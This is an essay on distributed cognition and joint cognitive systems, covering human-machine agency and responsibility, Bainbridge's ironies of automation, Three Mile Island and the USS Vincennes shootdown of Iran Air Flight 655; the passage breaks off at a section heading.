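# Distributed cognition and joint cognitive systems as accounts of shared human-machine agency

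## What it means to treat people and instruments as one cognitive system

Distributed cognition is the view that cognitive processes can spread over several people and their instruments, and that researchers can study them at that level. Engineers use a related idea, the joint cognitive system, to treat people and machines as one unit that controls a process, and they judge the unit by how well it performs. Since the 1980s researchers have applied these ideas to control rooms, ships' bridges and airline cockpits. Philosophers drew bolder conclusions from these descriptions. They argued that people and machines act together, and some argued that they also share moral responsibility. Lawmakers now face a related practical problem when they decide who must check an automated decision.

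A driver and a passenger are looking for a friend's street in a town neither knows. The passenger copies the address from a text message into a phone map. The phone estimates its position from satellite signals, a program computes a route, and the passenger reads the turns aloud while the driver steers. The map puts the marker at the wrong end of the street, but the driver notices the house numbers running the wrong way, turns round, and they arrive. The driver never saw the map, the passenger never touched the wheel, and the phone's marker was in the wrong place. One can say that two people found the street with the help of a phone, or that the whole arrangement found it, though it is not obvious how much the second answer commits anyone to.

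### Representational states and the unit of analysis

Cognitive science developed around the idea that thinking is information processing, in which a mind takes in, stores and transforms information and uses it to guide behaviour. Edwin Hutchins, the anthropologist whose fieldwork with ship navigators made distributed cognition well known, applied that idea to groups of people with tools. The philosopher Olle Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, quotes Hutchins's broad definition of computation as the "creation, transformation, and propagation of representational states". A representational state is a state of a medium (such as a chart, a dial, a memory or a spoken number) that carries information about something else.

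In the car, the address starts as text in a message. It becomes typed characters, then a marker on a map, a coloured line, the words "second left", and a memory that the driver holds for perhaps twenty seconds before turning the wheel. Each step is easy, and an observer in the back seat could follow most of them. That is part of the method's appeal, since nobody can watch a calculation inside someone's head.

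The unit of analysis is the thing whose behaviour a study sets out to explain. Suppose the driver misses a turning. A study of the driver alone might find that she reacted promptly to the words she heard. A study of everything in the car might find that the passenger read the turning out late because the map had just rotated. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, argue that a cognitive process extends as far as the functional relationships among its elements, wherever those elements are. They allow that the individual is sometimes the right unit. They describe three ways a process can spread: across the members of a group, between what is in the head and what is outside it, and through time, when the products of earlier work change what people do later. All three occur in the car. The third is easy to overlook, but surveyors and programmers did much of the navigating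 years before the trip.

Choosing a wide unit commits a researcher to very little. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, says that the distributed perspective makes no empirical claims of its own and that no set of experiments could prove or disprove it. It is a way of looking that researchers can use to form testable hypotheses. If a researcher may take the whole car as the unit whatever the facts are, that choice can't be evidence that the car and its occupants think. Blomberg reports a similar point from the philosopher Robert Rupert, that a scientist may need to study a person's surroundings closely to understand that person's thinking, even if all the thinking happens inside the skull.

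### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who describes people and machines as one system may be making any of these claims:

1. The system processes information.
2. The system thinks.
3. The system acts as an agent.
4. The system is morally responsible for what it does.

Each asserts more than the one above it, and each needs its own argument.

The easiest claim to establish is that people and instruments together process information. It holds if one can trace representational states from medium to medium. Philosophers who think that minds stay inside heads can accept this claim. Blomberg cites Rupert, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa as critics who grant that such systems compute but deny that this makes them cognitive.

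A payroll office processes information too, so anyone who moves from processing to thinking has to explain which processing counts. Blomberg asks whether every computation is cognitive, or only the kind that connects in the right way to a living organism. Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science whom Blomberg discusses, gets around this by redefining "cognition" as a technical term: a system is cognitive if it produces knowledge, though only the people in it know anything. The car with its occupants and phone easily meets that standard, but calling it cognitive is then a fairly weak claim. The more interesting claim is that the whole system remembers or reasons much as a person does. Hutchins does sometimes mean this, since Blomberg finds that he attributes perception, memory and even confirmation bias to a navigation team and denies that such words are metaphors.

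Showing that such a system is an agent takes a further argument. Neuroscientists describe parts of the brain as interpreting signals from other parts, but nobody considers the visual cortex an agent. The arguments for extending a mind into its tools also don't carry over easily to groups. One such argument is that a system's boundary should enclose the places where information flows densely. By that test, the driver and passenger in the car are not one system, since only a few spoken words connect the passenger's map-reading to the driver's steering. Blomberg makes the same objection about the telephone line that joined Hutchins's navigators.

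Blomberg concludes that defenders of distributed cognition must first make it plausible that the group is an agent, because only then is there a good reason to call its information processing *its* thinking. He concedes that this order looks backwards, since the claim that the system is an agent needs at least as much defence. So a defender may have to argue for the claims in a different order from the list, which ranks them by strength.

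Showing that something has agency would not settle whether it is morally responsible. Very young children and animals clearly act, but people generally take them to lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

### Three theories that share their examples

Writers often use "distributed cognition" and "the extended mind" as synonyms, and conflate both with the joint cognitive system. The three theories differ in what they cover and in what would support them.

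Distributed cognition covers any mix of people and tools, at any scale. Hutchins applies it to areas within a single brain, to crews, and to the emergence of a language in a community. The researcher has to find out whether a system has a centre and where its boundaries lie, both of which depend on how densely information flows through it. In his everyday example of a queue, people record the order of their arrival with their own bodies, so nobody has to memorise it, and part of the record disappears when someone leaves. Hutchins (2008) argues more generally that decisions and judgements often make more sense as properties of the whole system than of any one participant.

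Engineers approached the joint cognitive system with a different concern, control. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist and a founder of cognitive systems engineering (the field that designs and studies such systems), calls a system cognitive if it can control what it does. A joint cognitive system consists of two or more systems, at least one of them cognitive, and is defined by the job it does. Hollnagel and his co-author David Woods later gave a more demanding definition, which Bade (2008) quotes in *Cognitive systems*, a review of their books. It says that a cognitive system must also be able to change its behaviour based on experience, in order to prevent disorder that would otherwise develop.

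Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, work the idea out for driving, with driver and vehicle as the unit. The unit is in control if nothing unexpected happens, or if it can avoid the unwanted results when something does. Four loops of control run at the same time:

- tracking, which keeps speed and lane position steady from moment to moment;
- regulating, which sets the target speed and the position relative to other traffic;
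- monitoring, which follows the traffic, the signs and the state of the car;
- targeting, which sets the destination.

The misplaced marker on the phone is a fault in targeting, and it affects the levels below. Correcting the destination changes the plan, which may lead the driver to brake hard or turn somewhere awkward. An engineer can use this model to predict how a navigation aid will affect the rest of the driving without deciding whether the car has a mind.

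The extended mind thesis starts from one person. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a tool can be part of its user's mind if the user relies on it in the right way, as a man with Alzheimer's disease might rely on a notebook. Hutchins takes this to describe one kind of cognition, since minds extend only some of the time and there is always an organism at the centre. Richard Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, treats extension as a matter of degree. He asks how much information passes between person and tool, how dependably the tool is available, and how far the user trusts and has personalised it. Traffic signs score low, while a personalised map on one's own phone scores higher and might qualify. In the car, the phone could conceivably be part of the passenger's mind if the passenger owns it and has used it for a long time. It is hardly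 part of the driver's, since she only hears what the passenger reads out.

| | Distributed cognition | Joint cognitive system | Extended mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Any mix of people and tools, at any scale | People and machines that together control a process | One person and a closely integrated tool |
| Boundary depends on | Flow of information, at the scale under study | The process under control | How deeply the tool enters that person's thinking |
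| Centre | None needed | None needed, though the purpose is often the human operator's | The person |
| Question about the car | How did the address get from the message to the steering? | Did driver, car and map stay in control? | Is the phone part of its owner's mind? |

Evidence for one theory can therefore be nearly useless for another. If trials showed that drivers with a phone map get lost less often, the result would matter a good deal to an engineer judging a joint cognitive system, but a philosopher would learn almost nothing from it about whether the phone is part of anyone's mind.

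### Agency in a weak and a strong sense

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, in the broadest sense, anything that changes something else acts on it, so agents are virtually everywhere. That sense is too broad to be useful here. The encyclopedia's entry on action distinguishes what a fire does from what a cat does when it stalks a bird, and both from what a person does when intentionally going to the store.

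Two senses of agency matter for human-machine systems. In the weak sense, agency is goal-directed control, in which a system adjusts its behavior to reach or maintain some state. In the strong sense, agency is the capacity to act on intentions and for reasons, which is what most philosophers of action have meant by the word. The strong sense also covers some unintended acts. For example, a driver who means only to turn left may enter a one-way street from the wrong end, and she has still done both things.

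The car with its occupants and phone has agency in the weak sense. When the driver misses a turning, the program computes a new route and she follows it. Hollnagel holds that it makes practical sense to describe cognitive systems *as if* they had a purpose, but adds that a joint system's purpose is often just that of the human in it. Some theorists would not call a machine an agent even in the weak sense. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 account the encyclopedia summarises, count bacteria as minimal agents because they keep themselves alive, and exclude artificial systems because these do nothing similar. The engineers' usage is looser and requires only control.

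Strong agency is much harder to show. The driver and the passenger each have intentions, so a defender has to find a further intention that belongs to the whole system. Part of the disagreement is about mental states in general. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that it is right to ascribe beliefs and intentions wherever doing so yields good predictions. On that view, there is little reason not to ascribe them to a system. Anyone who also requires the right kind of internal states will want far more evidence.

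Heersmink takes a middle position. When a person uses a tool so familiar that they stop noticing it, he considers the two a single extended agent, because together they form intentions and carry them out. He does not consider a large laboratory with no central controller an agent, however much knowledge it produces. This makes it harder to base system agency on distributed cognition, because the systems that best illustrate cognition without a centre fail his test.

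### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* illustrates causal responsibility with a faulty gasket that makes a car break down. This kind of responsibility implies no blame. Moral responsibility makes praise or blame appropriate, and it depends on what a person was capable of and could have foreseen. A young child can cause an accident without being morally responsible for it, as can an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. Legal responsibility is assigned by a court or a statute. Its purposes include settling who is liable and compensating people harmed in accidents, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy.

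The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used all of these senses of "responsible" in a 1968 story, part of which Hippo Reads reprints. A captain who lost his ship insists that exceptional winter storms were responsible. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, and a civil court finds him responsible for the loss of life and property. The narrator adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths. Doctors have also judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane.

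According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, computers can obscure even the causal connection between a person's actions and their eventual consequences, and an inquiry into a computer-related disaster usually leads in many directions.

Heersmink discusses a real case involving the phone map program that Apple introduced in 2012. It directed drivers bound for Fairbanks International Airport in Alaska onto a taxiway across from the runway, and sent others, bound for the Australian town of Mildura, off the highway into a national park. Apple removed the executive in charge of the software. Heersmink thinks the drivers were also accountable to some degree, since one might expect a person to hesitate before driving onto a taxiway. The program was plainly among the causes, but he does not hold it responsible, because it has no intentions and no penalty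 could matter to it. He accepts that a team of engineers can share responsibility for releasing a dangerous product, so he objects to including the machine, not to blaming groups. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson would include the machine. In his view, which he calls joint responsibility, moral responsibility belongs to the whole, made up of people and things, that carried out the act.

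## Control rooms and the first theory of joint cognitive systems, 1979 to 1987

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The valve's indicator light had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut. But the light showed only the electrical command sent to the valve, and no instrument on the panel directly showed the valve's position. More than a hundred alarms, both trivial and urgent, went off in the first few minutes. A gauge that was misleading under these conditions led the operators to believe there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

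The light represented the command sent to the valve, but the operators took it to represent the state of the valve itself. This can be called operator error. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) say that the accident made the label "human error" much more prominent, but they argue that an investigation should start from a wrong action and not end there. An investigator who also examines the panel finds that the light was misleading.

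Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, traces research on how operators think to European studies from the decade before the accident. After the accident, Hollnagel and two colleagues at Risø, a Danish national laboratory, were trying to make sense of incident reports, interviews and simulator recordings. In their 1981 method, they first put the raw records of an event on a timeline. They then redescribed what the operator did in general terms, such as a strategy for gathering information, and compared cases. The last step was to describe what competent operators do without referring to any particular plant. Designers could then apply this general description to new equipment to predict how people would perform with it. According to Sanderson, Hollnagel and his colleagues meant the method as a practical tool for engineers.

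### Dividing the work by list

Engineers had usually decided what operators should do by comparing them with machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts asked which functions "should be performed by human operators and which by machine elements" (quoted in Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024, *The ironies of ‘human factors’*). Engineers answered with two columns, one for what "men are better at", such as judgement and improvisation, and one for what "machines are better at", such as speed and tireless repetition. The columns were later nicknamed MABA-MABA.

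This appealed to designers because they already had a precise vocabulary for describing machines and could extend it to people. Hollnagel and Dekker complain that the comparison was always made in terms suited to machines, and so rarely favoured the human. They also recall Taylor and Garvey's 1959 analogy with Procrustes, the robber of Greek legend who made his guests fit his bed. In the analogy, designers could "shorten" people by restricting what they were allowed to do, or "stretch" them with specialised training.

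That complaint is partly about attitude, and a designer could think better of operators and still use the list. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, raises a more damaging objection, which she credits to several earlier writers. A list leaves out how the person and the computer will work together, and what will keep the person skilled and motivated. One of her examples is "graceful degradation", the tendency to get worse gradually under strain instead of failing all at once. It appeared on lists of this kind as a human advantage, but Bainbridge warns designers against building it into computers, where it is a drawback because the person who has to notice a failure needs it to be obvious.

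The abilities in the two columns aren't fixed either. People may well be better than machines at handling unfamiliar events, partly because they have been handling the familiar ones. If a designer gives all the routine work to the machine, people may lose this advantage. Knee and Schryver, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, likewise concluded that the traditional division of work could not carry over to much more sophisticated systems. They suggested treating computer assistants that share control with the operator as members of a team.

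### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about plants that run continuous industrial processes. Her argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer can't think how to automate, an arbitrary set that often comes with little support. These tasks are of two kinds, watching the automatic system and taking over (or calling someone who can) when it goes wrong.

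Taking over a process requires practised skill. Experienced operators can move the output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has mostly been watching may control the process like a novice. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction a moment earlier. And since people usually take over because something has gone wrong, the job then requires more skill than usual.

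Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, which Bainbridge compares to forgetting a school subject after passing the exam and not thinking about it since. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. She reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

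Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Operators of manual plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in during an emergency has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge thinks that operators cannot do some of the monitoring expected of them. Citing studies of vigilance, she says that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm system therefore has to do the watching, but someone must then notice when that system fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

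Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. If engineers installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, but the computer is there because human judgement was thought inadequate for the task. Legislators later gave much the same job to people who check automated decisions.

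Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may require the greatest spending on training, because their operators intervene least often and so get the least practice. She adds that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

Bainbridge's paper is a short review and reports no new experiment. Several steps in its argument rest on earlier studies, while others rest on plausible reasoning or first-hand knowledge, such as her story of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. The studies she cites on computer assistance had mixed results. Ephrath found that the system did worse with a computer's help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Ephrath and Young found manual control better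 for a single control loop and an autopilot better in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Automation therefore sometimes helps, which is compatible with the ironies Bainbridge describes.

She suggests that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant could shut itself down. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, she says, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Such a design gives up some of the machine's performance so that the person and the machine perform better together.

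### The combined system as the thing to design

Such a trade makes sense only if the goal is to improve the pair. Hollnagel and Woods made that goal the basis of a new field in *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999). Earlier research on people and machines had mostly addressed physical and physiological questions, such as whether someone could reach a switch or read a dial. Hollnagel and Woods wanted to address cognitive functions, which were becoming a larger part of the job as automation took over the manual work.

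Hollnagel and Woods also denied that one can take such a system apart like a mechanism. Researchers generally accepted that operators rely on a mental model of the machine. The two added that the machine has an "image" of the operator, which the designer must try to match to the people who will use it. The valve light at Three Mile Island suited an operator who would remember, amid the alarms, that it showed only the command sent to the valve. This mismatch shows up only when one studies the light and the operators together, because the light worked properly and a test of the operators alone would have given no reason to ask about it. Researchers later found similar mismatches in airline cockpits, where pilots took actions that suited one setting of the automation while it was in another.

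The essay *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’* reproduces their demanding definition of a cognitive system. Such a system pursues goals, manipulates symbols, draws on knowledge of the world and can look at a problem in more than one way. It also plans and changes its actions using knowledge of itself and its environment. They wrote that people obviously qualify, that machines potentially do, and that a man-machine system "regarded as a whole is definitely a cognitive system".

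"Definitely" seems too quick. An operator meets all of these conditions without the machine, so it is not surprising that a larger system containing the operator appears to meet them too, much as a car with a radio in it plays music. It would take a further argument to show that the whole system has knowledge of itself beyond what the operator knows. The engineers did not need that argument, because the way people and machines depend on each other's behaviour was already a reason to test them together.

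### Answers to accept and instruments to use

Woods, then at a Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, drew out what this meant for design two years later in *Cognitive Technologies*. He asks the reader to imagine a computer consultant of a kind then popular, an expert system that reaches conclusions using knowledge taken from human specialists. The user starts a session, and the machine then controls which data the user collects. It offers a solution, perhaps with an explanation, and the user accepts or overrides it.

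Woods observes that designers in this arrangement use the person as an interface between the machine and the world. The user gathers data for the machine and filters out its bad solutions. If users resist, designers tend to treat this as a defect in the users. Woods quotes a proposal to let physicians enter facts they considered important even if the program made no use of them.

He also quotes an account of engineers who used a program to lay out integrated circuits. The engineer could either do the whole job or give it all to the program. But when the program left five wires unconnected, the engineer was supposed to connect them without knowing why it had put everything else where it did, so he had to think through the whole problem from the beginning. Bainbridge described the same difficulty with leftover tasks in industrial plants.

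Woods worries mainly about what he calls a responsibility/authority double-bind, in which the user is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the machine's answer. If wrongly overriding the machine would have very serious consequences, the user may never override it. Other users find grounds to reject everything. When people refer a problem to a human specialist, by contrast, they usually hand over both authority and responsibility.

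Woods considers having the user solve the problem independently and compare answers. He objects that this duplicates the machine's work, when a person and a machine with different knowledge might accomplish more by combining what they know. It also requires users to maintain expertise they seldom use. He notes that researchers knew very little about how well people can tell a machine's good answers from its bad ones.

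He proposes instead that the machine be treated as an instrument for the person solving the problem. It might warn that a step in the person's plan lacks a precondition, point out side effects or bring up information the person has overlooked. Some researchers were building programs that criticised a user's plan, and others were building displays for examining the problem. In both approaches the person stays in charge, and the system is judged by whether person and machine together do better than either could alone.

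Woods had two kinds of evidence. The first came from studies by Alty and Coombs of people who went to human advisers for help with computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution. The solution usually solved a problem, but often not quite the one the person had. In the better sessions, the adviser and the person worked out together what the problem was. Woods drew the parallel between these human advisers and machines.

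The second kind was a mathematical analysis by Sorkin and Woods, who modelled an automatic alarm and a human operator as two decision makers in series. The alarm responds first, and the operator weighs its signal against other evidence before acting. They found that the pair could do much better or much worse than the alarm alone, depending mainly on how readily the alarm went off, how busy the operator was and how the operator monitored. Even a sensitive alarm was much less useful to the operator if it was biased towards or against reporting an event. An alarm that goes off at the slightest sign of trouble rarely misses anything, but the operator learns very little from each alert.

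Woods thought an automated decision system could be a good solution when the problem was that the work put people in danger. But he objected to designers who built a problem-solving machine first and only afterwards asked which part of the work was going badly.

### Technicians and a fault-finding program

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults. Woods and colleagues later used the results to assess arrangements in which the program directs the diagnosis by asking questions and the person supplies data. They report that this form of cooperation is very brittle when complications arise, such as situations the designers did not foresee, special local conditions, slips in carrying out an instruction, and bugs in the program.

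Someone has to notice when the program's plan no longer fits, and a technician who has only been fetching readings is badly placed to do it. A technician who has also been diagnosing the fault has more to go on, but this sort of program doesn't support that diagnosis, so the technician has to do it alongside the work the program requests.

Woods helped write both the paper on the experiment and the later assessment, which describes the findings on splitting responsibility from authority as "limited but consistent". Expert systems of the 1980s were also brittle themselves. A better program would presumably fail less often, but if Bainbridge is right, its users would also be less prepared when it did.

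The double bind can also arise without a computer. Woods and colleagues describe a study by Hirschhorn of a nuclear plant where, after Three Mile Island, managers told workers to follow every written procedure exactly. The regulator had encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures to prevent human error, but the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers could be blamed for departing from a procedure or for the result of following a bad one. They quietly developed their own way of getting things done, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

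Other research found that nuclear operators who worked from paper instructions during real or simulated accidents made two kinds of mistake. Some kept to the instructions after circumstances had changed. Others saw that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for example by missing a side effect. Stricter obedience would prevent some mistakes of the second kind but cause more of the first. This supports the engineers' case for a wide unit of analysis, because the problem was how the plant had divided authority between people and documents.

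### Keeping control, and where the system ends

In a 2005 book restating their theory, Hollnagel and Woods dropped symbol manipulation from the definition and based it on the ability to keep control. The change fits Hollnagel's other work, since Bade notes that he had been criticising information-processing psychology since the 1970s. It also separates the engineering theory more clearly from distributed cognition, which focuses on representational states.

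According to Sanderson, the book's joint cognitive systems can include rules as well as people and objects, so the nuclear workers' written procedures were part of the system. The book also restated Woods's 1985 contrast in new terms. In a passage Bade quotes, it distinguishes an artefact that amplifies what operators can do from one that interprets the process for them. Operators who depend on the second kind may gain only a shallow knowledge of the process, tied to how the display presents it.

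As Baxter explains in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, the boundary of a joint cognitive system depends on the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis. At Three Mile Island, an engineer who wanted to redesign the valve light could treat one operator and the panel as the system, and the valve and pumps as part of the process under control. Someone asking whether a night shift could keep the core cool would have to include the whole crew, the alarms, the written procedures and the automatic controls that started the emergency pumps. Someone asking why the procedures had left the crew so unprepared would also need to include the company and perhaps the regulator.

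This is convenient for an engineer, but it makes the agent hard to identify. If every joint cognitive system were an agent in the strong sense, with intentions of its own, the single accident would have involved at least three agents, one inside another. Which of them existed would seem to depend on what an investigator wanted to know. A philosopher could accept nested agents, as some do with a committee inside a company, but would need a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's investigation.

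The engineers' method does not supply that reason, since keeping control amounts to agency only in the weak sense. According to Baxter, cognitive systems engineering studies what a system does and why, but not how. That may be no great loss to someone who shares Dennett's view of beliefs and intentions, but anyone who thinks intentions require the right internal states will find that the method leaves out what is in dispute.

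*Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* calls the combined system an "organism with a life of its own", but explains that this means it has properties that arise from relations among its parts. A traffic jam also has such properties. It is similarly easy to read too much into the engineers' term "co-agency", which Baxter uses to mean that one should consider the person and the machine together. On his account, anybody using an artefact forms a joint cognitive system with it, although the field concentrates on equipment that is less predictable than most. A gardener with a spade would therefore qualify, even though only the gardener has intentions.

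## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had told their captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship, but the ship's computers had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who drew a reasonable conclusion from a misleading light, the Vincennes crew had accurate radar data, and most of the errors arose as people read information off displays and passed it on.

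Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the military inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, along with reviews of them by General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Even critics of Fogarty's conclusions rely on his reconstruction of events.

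### Aegis, the crew and the gunfight

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and anti-aircraft missiles. Aegis can follow many aircraft at once and share their tracks with other ships. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew had to judge that in the combat information centre, where the captain, Will Rogers, and his officers directed the fighting. They worked at consoles and talked over internal voice circuits.

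Four large screens in this room mapped each aircraft's position, course and speed, but they could not show altitude as it changed. An operator who wanted an aircraft's altitude had to select its track and read a number from a small display at the console.

The crew could not tell an aircraft's size from radar, so they also relied on its transponder, a radio that replies to a query with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, and American intelligence linked Mode II code 1100 with Iran's F-14s. Airliners reply in Mode III, but military aircraft can too, so a Mode III reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is civilian. Flight 655 transmitted code 6760 in Mode III from take-off until the missiles hit it.

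The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. In May 1987 Iraq had mistakenly attacked an American warship, the USS Stark, and new rules afterwards made clear that commanders did not have to wait to be fired on. Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. On the morning of 3 July Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship closed in and had been firing at the gunboats for about four minutes when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late.

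### Seven minutes

Sources give different clock times for what followed, so the table counts minutes from the first radar contact. The times are approximate because Fogarty's team had to estimate when some events happened. The total is also uncertain. Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire, and Fogarty counted seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to impact. These counts conflict, because impact came 38 seconds after Rogers turned the firing key.

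| Minutes | Recorded distance (nautical miles) and altitude | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 1 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Aegis matches the track with one from another ship, the USS Sides |
| 2 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warning to the aircraft |
| 3 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | A supervisor reports a military code, and the label becomes F-14 |
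| 4 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer tells headquarters that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 5 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 6 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
| 7 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key; the missiles hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

About three minutes in, one of the ship's guns jammed. The officer running the surface fight turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun at the gunboats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers kept his own screen on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had three minutes and forty seconds between first learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire.

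### From the displays to the captain

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner's track just after take-off, his transponder reader was aimed at the area around Bandar Abbas. The reader accepts replies from a set distance, which an operator has to adjust by hand as the aircraft moves. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor did not adjust it for almost ninety seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reader could have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground, which the supervisor would have mistaken for the airliner's. Nobody has confirmed which aircraft it was. Aegis never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655.

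The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit. Several colleagues believed they had also heard "F-14" from the ship's signals intelligence room, though the operator there denied having said it. Someone then tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screens. A tag holds at most 24 characters, which left little room to note that the identification rested on a single reading. The tag stayed in place, although the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports to the command team, told the inquiry that he queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III answer.

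The crew had two other chances to correct the misidentification but did not. The supervisor had checked a list of commercial flights when the track first appeared, but he didn't connect the track with Flight 655, which had departed late. About a minute after the F-14 report, an officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

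The altitude error reached Rogers more directly. In the last minute the information coordinator began calling out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the report on without checking it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers did not usually read the small display at his console, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it.

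Rogers also believed that airliners flew exactly along the centre of their air corridors. Flight 655 was just over three nautical miles off centre in a corridor 20 miles wide. His air-defence adviser's screen showed the whole corridor as a single line, which may have made an ordinary position look like a deviation.

Some of Rogers's information was correct, however. The aircraft was heading towards him, had left an airfield that the military used, and had not answered the warnings. Crowe thought these facts mattered more than the errors. He argued that without the F-14 report, the track would have kept its original label of assumed enemy, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. But a standing directive required that label for every track originating in Iran, so it carried no information about this particular aircraft. Crist ordered his command to correct the directive.

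The two reviewers also disagreed about the false reports of descent. Crist thought they might have been "pivotal", while Crowe doubted that they were decisive. Crowe put the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, but Crist described the adviser giving Rogers such warnings during the final minute and forty seconds. Fogarty's list of the voice circuits that the ship recorded does not include the one the coordinator used, so accounts of what he said and when depend on people's memories.

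Those memories were poor. The ship's report that day described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Flight 655 passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, about 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, and Fogarty concluded that one operator had remembered that figure as an earlier reading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced, also wrongly, that the aircraft had been diving outside its corridor at more than 500 miles an hour.

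### The reused track number

In another account of the false descent, the operators read their displays correctly but looked at the wrong aircraft. Aegis gives each track a number. The Vincennes first gave the airliner number 4474, while the Sides had it as 4131. When Aegis matched the two tracks, it kept 4131, and 4474 became available for reuse.

Hew (2017), in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, retells what happened next from Rogers's memoir and a reconstruction by Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" At least one crew member apparently typed in that number, but by then it belonged to another aircraft, which was descending and speeding up far away over the Gulf of Oman.

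Fogarty's timeline supports part of this. In the fifth minute after radar contact, a British warship transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Soon afterwards, a Vincennes operator selected 4474 for five seconds. The strike aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported for their supposed F-14. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots on the ship's recordings. The close match in speed is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence.

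Fogarty nevertheless concluded that no "crossover problem" had occurred, on the grounds that no two aircraft shared the number 4131 during the period. That does not rule out someone typing the old number, 4474, by mistake. However, the information coordinator remembered that the number had changed while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away, and the reports of a descent that reached the adviser in the last minute were his. The reused number may therefore explain what some operators saw but not what Rogers heard. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may instead have called out falling distances that listeners took for altitudes, or may have mixed up the two figures himself.

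### The same aircraft seen from the Sides

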